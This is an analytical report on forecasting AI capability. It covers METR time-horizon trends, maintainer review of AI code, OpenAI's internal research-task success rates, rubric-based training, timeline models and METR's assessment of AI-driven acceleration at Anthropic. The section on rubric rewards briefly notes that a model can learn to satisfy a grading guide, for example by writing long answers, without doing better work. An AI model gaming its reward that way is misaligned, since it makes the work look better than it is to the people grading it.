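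Some open-ended work takes years to evaluate. If it takes two years to find out whether a model chose a good research direction, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model by then will have a time horizon about a hundred times as long as that of the model being evaluated. Other work, such as advice about whether to invade a country, can never be fully evaluated because nobody can try both choices. John Chen, a professor at the University of Arizona, has models play the strategy game Civilization V instead, and found that they reason badly about the consequences of consequences. The game gives a clear result, but a forecaster still has to guess how well it represents foreign policy.

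Goals can also change during the work. Lee points out that real jobs link many tasks, involve other people and have aims that evolve, so an answer key written at the start may describe the wrong task by the end. The time-horizon tasks avoid this problem because they involve no back-and-forth with a person. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon study described its limits in a note for METR (2026). According to the note, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. A forecast that AI will handle such projects by 2030 can't be graded until someone decides how much help is allowed.

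### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their longer tasks by giving each task one point for each of 16 features it had. These features include limited resources, irreversible mistakes, a need to coordinate with others in real time, and no way for the agent to check its own work. No task scored above 8, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

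Witkin considers this a serious weakness of the time-horizon chart and quotes the researchers' own list of differences between their tasks and real ones. A program scores all of their tasks, none involve other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. On the messiest half of the tasks, no model at the time had a success rate above 30%.

That figure comes from models of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to present ability. For forecasting, the similar rates of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks matter more. If they stay similar, AI will manage messier tasks a fairly constant time after cleaner ones. But the comparison covers only the lower half of the scale. Applying it to a research paper means extrapolating both into the future and to a kind of work the study did not include.

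There is also a reason to expect the delay to grow, because companies already train their models heavily on tasks that a program can grade. METR explained in its January note that a gradable benchmark will overstate real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones companies have built for training, and such tasks are hard to build.

A task can be long without being messy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode, on which Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task that would probably take an engineer weeks, although METR estimated the model's time horizon at only about 12 hours. MirrorCode gives the agent a precise specification, and a program can check the result against it, so the agent can find and correct many of its own mistakes. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent could complete an equally long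 project with vague aims.

A job's price is no better a guide to when AI will be able to do it. OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success rates on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance software jobs that clients had paid for. Higher-paid jobs should generally take longer, so models ought to fail them more often, and according to METR's note it is unclear why they don't. A forecaster therefore can't assume that AI will be able to do cheap jobs before expensive ones.

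### When people judge the whole result

Automated grading of software usually relies on tests, but maintainers also care whether new code is clear and fits the rest of the project. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study that compared test results with maintainers' judgments. Four experienced maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 solutions that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automated tests.

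The maintainers also reviewed human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how inconsistent expert judgment can be. To allow for this, the researchers scored the models relative to that 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, the model would score 50%.

Even after this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than with automated tests. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimated time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. At 3.6 months per doubling, that drop amounts to only nine or ten months of progress.

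The delay stays at nine or ten months only if both measures improve equally fast, and the study found signs that they don't. Scores based on the maintainers' judgment rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This evidence is weaker because there were only about 59 solutions per model, so a measured approval rate near 50% could easily be 13 points too high or too low.

Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style or for damaging other code, but a meaningful share had not fixed the original problem. In those cases the automated tests were faulty, and better tests might have caught the error without human judgment. The study may also understate the models' abilities, because their solutions came from runs recorded earlier and they could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor normally would.

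### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026 METR tested models on work closer to its own research by having them design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

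Both statements can be true if the bar marks competent work and a useful design has to be better than that. A clear, workable evaluation may still not be one that METR would choose to build. A forecaster who asked when AI would design acceptable evaluations might record a success in 2026, while one who asked when METR would want to use them would not have a success to record yet.

The ratings show progress, but they have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above" or work out how far away the next rating is. Designs may also have been improving steadily for years and have only now come near the bar. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on coding and optimisation. It is therefore fairly clear that models are improving, but not how fast, and Matt Putz, a co-author, expects trends on such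 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) shows how to set up such a test. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and politics. Experts gave each critique an overall rating and also rated several qualities, including whether it attacked a central point, how well the attack succeeded, and how much of the critique was irrelevant.

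A model can then be scored on whether it ranks critiques of the same text in the same order as the experts, and on how close its ratings are to theirs. Suppose the experts rate two critiques 0.8 and 0.3, and a model rates them 0.6 and 0.1. The model has the order right, but each rating is 0.2 too low.

METR (2026) used this dataset in September as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Repeating such a test with each new model would produce the trend line that open-ended work usually lacks. But the answer key consists of the experts' opinions, so a model with better judgment would lose marks where it disagreed with them. The test also measures whether a model can recognise a good criticism, which may be easier than writing one.

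### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further and measured how often its coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates these success rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A forecaster can extend these figures, but adding the same number of points each time would eventually push the success rate past 100%. A common solution is to use the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the shorter tasks, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.9. If the odds grew by the same factor over the next seven months, the success rate would reach 71% in May 2027. For the longer tasks, the same method gives 66%.

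This forecast's main weakness is that the tasks were not fixed. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. If growing trust led researchers to delegate harder tasks, the figures would understate progress. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but those tasks become less representative of the work people need done.

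The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
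| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Checkability does not explain this order, and someone who had ranked these tasks only by how easily a program could grade them would have made large mistakes. The agents did worst at writing code for running a model, even though engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it is. They did well at communication, which depends much more on judgment. The figures don't show that checkability is unimportant, because the tasks may also differ in length, and a short message is easier to write than a large change to a complicated program.

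The figures cover tasks that a person has already chosen and described. Choosing what to work on is more open-ended, and agents still do little of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents at every stage of research between January and August, but rarely used them for high-level planning. The people who developed GPT-6 Astra credited all its main ideas to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. The change among pre-training researchers is in the expected direction, but the evidence for it is a few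 people's recollections.

OpenAI's staff also say that agents lack "research taste" and that their work needs close review. Yet 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the company's newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent can therefore be very valuable even if it fails more than half of the longer tasks when left alone, so predicting how well agents will work alone is a poor way to predict how useful they will be.

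### A research intern by September

One dated prediction about research work has already reached its target date. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and in September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded. The company says the system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

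This is modest evidence for predictability. OpenAI set the goal, did the work and graded the result, and its description includes no success rate. An agent that only sometimes finishes a task lasting several days would therefore qualify. Agents completed only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so OpenAI would probably have missed its date if the goal had required success most of the time. And because the tasks had to be well defined, the goal left out much of what makes research open-ended.

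### How far benchmarks overstate real work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to criticize forecasts based on time horizons. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. By Naam's calculation, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, at roughly six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

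Naam thinks much of the gap comes from how people build benchmarks. A program has to judge each result, so benchmark builders favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the confusion of ordinary work. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose every task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2 hours 50 minutes, every task in the longer group takes 5 hours 40 minutes, and success falls with length in the way METR's curve assumes. The curves through OpenAI's figures then give these horizons:

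| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Over the same seven months, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown almost fourfold. The gap therefore widened by a factor of 1.5 at 50% success and 3 at 80%. Naam's conclusion is much stronger for reliable work than for work that succeeds half the time. The 80% figures are less certain, however, because they lie far below the two groups of tasks that determine the curve.

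The size of the gap changes too. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. Outside contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as staff who know the code, and OpenAI's estimates presumably describe such staff, so this difference could explain much or all of the gap. If so, the benchmark and the internal data may be consistent about what the models can do and differ mainly in whose hours they count.

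Naam argues that a tenfold difference in human speed is too small to explain a 33-fold gap. This is correct at 80% success, where a factor of about 3.3 would remain unexplained. Errors in METR's human timings could account for some of that, but they might equally mean the real gap is larger, because the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated could apply in either direction.

The remaining difference is mostly in reliability. On these calculations, OpenAI's agents became much better at sometimes finishing a long task, but hardly more dependable on short ones. One possible cause is that some short requests are impossible to carry out as written. If 15% of them are, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for impossible requests, but it requires a guess at how common they are.

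Reliability matters more when work is hard to check. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a checkable task, a user can run it five times and keep a result that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 97% of the time. For an open-ended task, the user may not be able to tell the good attempts from the bad ones. METR said in its January note that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating, partly because their results are hard to verify. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide to open-ended work than the 50% horizon, and even 80% may be too low.

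### Five doublings behind

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI performance on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam acknowledges that seven doublings can close even a 100-fold gap, and therefore puts more weight on the difference in growth rates than on the size of the gap.

| If the horizon for real work doubles every | It reaches today's benchmark level in |
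|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 25 months |
| 19 months | 8 years |

The benchmark and real work improve equally fast only in the top row. Real work would then stay 18 months behind, and a forecaster could add 18 months to every date from the benchmark trend. In the other rows the delay keeps growing, because the benchmark horizon continues to rise while real work catches up with today's level. The last row uses the slow growth in the rough 80% estimates, which come from only seven months of data. That is too little to support an eight-year forecast, but it shows how much the delay depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured well.

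### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

These growth rates depend partly on transfer, which is when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Developers can train models on enormous numbers of mathematics and programming problems. If the skills carry over to management and research planning, rapid progress in mathematics is an early sign of progress in those areas too. Otherwise, the Riemann proof is little help in predicting when AI will run a department.

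Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single capability index predicts many results. People who expect strong transfer can cite this correlation, but most of those benchmarks have answer keys, so it is weak evidence about work without them. Newer models also tend to be larger and trained on more data, which could raise scores on two tests even if training for one had no effect on the other.

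An experiment that changes only the training can separate those explanations. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that, for most models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas. The researchers then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities.

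This evidence supports transfer, but only with the right kind of training. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with Qwen and Gemma suggests that transfer also depends on the model. Both studies measured transfer mostly with short tests, so neither shows whether practice at mathematics makes a model better at running a project for three months.

### Training with written grading guides

Developers may not need transfer if they can train models on open-ended work directly. One way is to write a rubric, or grading guide. A research plan might earn three points for a testable hypothesis and two for a fair comparison, and lose two for ignoring an obvious alternative explanation. A second model scores each plan against the rubric, and the total serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, replacing the right-or-wrong mark used for mathematics answers.

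Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small model with rubrics for medical and scientific questions and compared it with versions trained on a judge's single overall rating. The rubric method scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench in relative terms. So breaking a vague judgment into specific questions can produce a much more useful training signal, even when no program can check the answer.

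But HealthBench itself uses written criteria, so the training resembled the test. A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without doing better work. For example, a model trained on scores that aren't corrected for length may learn to write long answers. Rubrics are probably most useful where an expert can list in advance what good work contains, and less useful where the hard part is noticing something that nobody thought to list.

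OpenAI's 2025 gold-medal model, which wrote its proofs in prose, is the best-known sign that training can work without automatic checks. But a proof is still right or wrong, and experts usually agree on which, so going from proofs to research strategies is a larger step than going from numerical answers to proofs.

### The case for a lasting gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

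A gap this large could mean that, around 2030, AI is vastly better than any person at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse than people at most office jobs. World economic growth could then stay below 10% a year even while AI proved thousands of theorems. This future has been easier to imagine since the autumn of 2026, because some of the mathematical progress it involves has already happened.

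Several pieces of evidence suggest that the gap is growing, but none is strong. The maintainers' approval of AI code rose more slowly than test scores. OpenAI's internal horizons grew more slowly than METR's, especially at 80% success. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. But AI performance improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, and METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose noticeably in a year.

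If the gap between benchmarks and open-ended work were growing, forecasters could no longer get a date for open-ended work by adding a fixed delay to a benchmark trend. The gap could grow even if open-ended progress were fast. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, for example, doubled in seven months.

Anyone who expects the gap to last also has to explain why it could not close suddenly. AI agents might become good enough at judging research to supply the training signal that is now missing, or a new method might let models learn from far fewer examples of slow, expensive feedback. Either would break the current trend, and we can't tell from present success rates when that might happen. iXBT reports that one OpenAI researcher, who still feels better than the models at spotting promising ideas, was not at all sure this would last.

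The next rounds of internal data should help decide between these views, provided companies keep their methods the same. If success on two-to-four-hour tasks is near 71% in May 2027, progress will have continued at its 2026 pace. The share of 15-minute tasks that agents complete will be more informative. It was about 80% in October on the rough curve above, and if it has barely changed while METR's horizon has grown another fourfold, Naam's argument will be much harder to rebut.

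## How do forecasters put a date on general ability?

To estimate when an AI could replace a whole research team, forecasters build timeline models, which are sets of formulas that combine a measured trend with assumptions about how much ability that milestone needs and how the pace of progress will change before then. Even a reliable trend for 15-minute tasks would not be enough to date the milestone without such assumptions, many of which are educated guesses.

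Early forecasts started from the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how forecasters estimated the brain's operations per second and worked out when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050. AI Futures Project thinks the approach has a surprisingly good record. But Moravec's first prediction was wrong and the later dates have not arrived, so this can only mean that some old dates are close to what forecasters expect now.

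### From a time horizon to an automated coder

AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the human brain. The first milestone in its model is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The calculation begins with METR's time horizons and their doubling time. In December 2025, forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used a median doubling time of 5.5 months.

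Forecasters then choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work at 80% success, but he wondered whether one month might be enough or 100 years necessary. Forecasters should require a longer horizon if agents that pass month-long benchmark tasks still fail at a month of ordinary coding, as Naam's comparison suggests.

Next the forecasters allow the trend to speed up or slow down. They measure progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If chip supplies or research staff grow more slowly, effective compute does too, and the date moves later. The date moves earlier if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. The group expects doublings to get easier because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. That would make the horizon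 infinite, which doubling at a steady rate can't achieve in a finite time.

The last part of the model is feedback, in which AI that writes code lets a company run experiments sooner, which produces better AI, which writes more code. In the model, this loop is limited because experiments need chips however quickly the code is written, and because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Once coding is automated, further gains come mostly from research taste. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's. It would make the company's human researchers unnecessary.

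Whether progress then explodes is uncertain even within the model. If better taste is the only source of improvement, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last under median settings. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

The forecasters run the model many times, each time drawing every uncertain number from a range, and get a spread of dates. They then adjust the result by judgment. Lifland's settings gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

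### How far each assumption moves the date

A stripped-down version shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours, as METR measured in November 2026, and the milestone requires 167 hours, or one working month. The number of doublings is:

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6

That takes about 9 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 18 months if each takes seven. If real work needs a horizon ten times longer, that adds 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster rate or 23 at the slower one.

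| Required horizon | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Ten times longer | September 2028 | May 2030 |

All four calculations start from the same measurement, but their dates differ by almost three years. Adjusting for real work adds more time than the growth from 27 hours to a working month.

If the trend bends, the forecast dates change little for near milestones but a lot for distant ones. The next table shows how many months the horizon would take to reach each length if the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

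| Each doubling takes | One working month | One working year | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 9 | 17 | 27 |
| The same time | 9 | 22 | 46 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10 | 29 | 87 |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months because the ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total. All three rows fit past data almost equally well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity, noting that changing the number that controls the bend can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

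### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, built a model with 8 adjustable numbers where the AI Futures Model has 33. It doesn't use time horizons at all. Its central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C·S is effective compute. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. The share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it.

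People do the remaining tasks. If AI does 90% of them almost instantly, each person can concentrate on the other 10%, and the team's labour goes ten times as far. The model turns this into research output with a second formula:

research output = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, and the exponents α and ζ (zeta) control how much extra labour and computing power help. Output then raises S, with diminishing returns, and a higher S raises f.

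A rough calculation from the note's starting values shows where its date comes from. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and this calculation uses the midpoint, 37.5%. The largest uncertainty is how much effective compute must grow to raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%.

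| Growth needed to go from 50% to 73% | Date when AI does 99% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | End of 2028 |
| 17-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 67-fold | Spring 2034 |

These dates assume effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year. The full model, which also includes feedback from automation, diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power after 2029, has a median of 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

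The simpler model has the advantage of being easier to criticise, but its agreement with the AI Futures Model is weak confirmation because Kwa based it on that model and took many of its values from earlier models and from asking colleagues. It is also untested, and a backtest is probably impossible because AI did so little AI research before 2025 that the older data contain almost none of the effect the model is meant to predict.

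### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first detailed outside evidence about that effect came in November 2026. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Progress that used to take two years would take about 18 months at the lower rate and 8 months at the higher one.

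METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the present acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but outsiders still cannot test the 80% figure.

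The public evidence also varies more than "twice as fast" suggests. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' AI models. That figure may be lower because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This need not contradict a doubling of progress. In Kwa's simpler model, α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so multiplying labour by 12 multiplies research output by only 1.3 to 2.4, because a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain.

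Kwa (2026) also tried to infer productivity from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output if the code was as good and as concise as before. That assumption is doubtful, since AI may write longer code than people do, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

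### Faster research or a bigger training run?

The main rival explanation for the acceleration is increased spending on training. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Claude Mythos costs about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggests that it is about five times larger. A company that suddenly spends far more on one training run gets abilities sooner than it otherwise would have, but it can't keep increasing its spending at that rate.

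The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection to METR's report. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that Ord finds Anthropic's scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for a one-off jump from Mythos's bigger training run. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.

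METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw the internal figures and Ord did not, so its finding deserves more weight on that question. But the finding doesn't fully answer him, because a single unusually large run could lift the scores even if Anthropic's total computing power kept growing at its usual pace. Ord's figure still leaves an acceleration, and it falls within the range METR considers possible.

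The difference affects forecast dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Applying the same 80% to Ord's figure gives only 1.3.

Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI was speeding up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August it reported a speedup factor below 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the AI models of mid-July had already passed the threshold of 2. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed this threshold. The uncertainty ranged from 1.3 to 3,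 so the difference between 1.97 and 2 was not a sound basis for deciding.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so it is easy to see how its forecasters have changed their minds. The superhuman coder in the table is a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, model | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 |
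| April 2025, Lifland's own view | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025, model | Superhuman coder | About the end of 2031 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder | Late 2029 and 2032 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026, all the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

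The November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The shift in dates from April to November is larger than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder.

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new. If a forecaster's dates always move in the same direction, the first change should have been larger. These dates moved in both directions. The reasons for each change are a better guide to the quality of the forecasts than the fact that the dates changed.

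The forecast moved to later dates in December 2025 mainly because the group repaired its model, which it says changed its views more than new evidence did. With median settings, one version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old version ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the effect of early AI systems. The April 2025 forecast therefore rested partly on a mistake, although Lifland had set his own date later than the model's.

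Events played a larger part in the spring revision. At AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and newer AI models stayed on the fast trend. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgment alone brought his date forward by about six months.

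The November revision depends mostly on METR's report. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, there had been less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by that month. When the group kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

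Selecting simulations in this way assumes that the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. A surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster gives the model an 80% chance of being broadly right and gives the other 20% to some unknown alternative, under which the speed-up was 30% likely. After the surprise, the chance that the model is broadly right falls to about 35%. The group discusses what its model got wrong, but had reached no firm conclusion when it published.

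It also used several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their rough agreement supports the arithmetic more than the date, since most of the methods extend the same recent speed-up, much of it measured at one company.

In December 2025, Lifland gave about a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before mid-2027, and the same chance that it would arrive after 2085. Eleven months later, he expected the harder milestone in 2027. Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, but progress accelerated in the first year.

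Much of this updating was therefore sensible, given how weak the forecasters' models were. They were right to change their forecasts when METR reported something they had thought very unlikely. Whether they changed them too much depends on whether the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 or 2. Forecasters have overreacted to single striking results before, as Cotra apparently did with Opus 4.6. The forecasters' November statement gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so it can be graded soon.

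Other forecasters started from different estimates and also shortened their timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had also written in advance that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Stating such a condition beforehand makes it easier to tell whether a later update is a response to evidence. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong about the speed-up in 2026, which he had expected to be between 1.15 and 1.3.

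### Company leaders' dates

AI company leaders know more about unreleased systems than outside forecasters do, but they have investors and governments to persuade. In the best-known company forecast that gives a date, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and listed four abilities such a system would have.

| Ability | Evidence by early December 2026 |
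|---|---|
| Match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Strong in mathematics, not shown in most other fields |
| Use any interface open to a person doing digital work | High benchmark scores, mixed results on real websites |
| Work on tasks for hours, days or weeks, as a highly capable employee would | Often hours, weeks only on some precisely specified software projects |
| Control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections | Hard to grade, because Anthropic set no level of success |

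The prediction has until early 2027, and so far it looks partly right. A judge who required all four abilities in one system would probably call it wrong, mainly because of the third. OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, and no company would call an employee with that record highly capable. A more lenient judge could cite the Riemann hypothesis result. Anthropic was closer about mathematics than the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median forecast put such a result 27 years away.

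Anthropic gave no probability, so its prediction has no Brier score. Since 2001, according to AI Futures Project, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028. A single 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so his score will reveal little about his skill.

OpenAI's next dated goal is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The company says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express. As with the research intern it announced in September 2026, OpenAI will both build the system and judge the result. The test would be fairer if OpenAI published beforehand which research tasks the system must complete and how often.

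### One date for many abilities

Some critics argue that if AI can prove famous theorems but can't reliably do an ordinary office job, "general ability" has no arrival date, because different abilities arrive years apart. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a version of this argument in 2025, when many readers took METR's first time-horizon study to confirm that AI could replace most workers within five years. The study measured software tasks and did not set a time horizon at which an AI could replace a worker.

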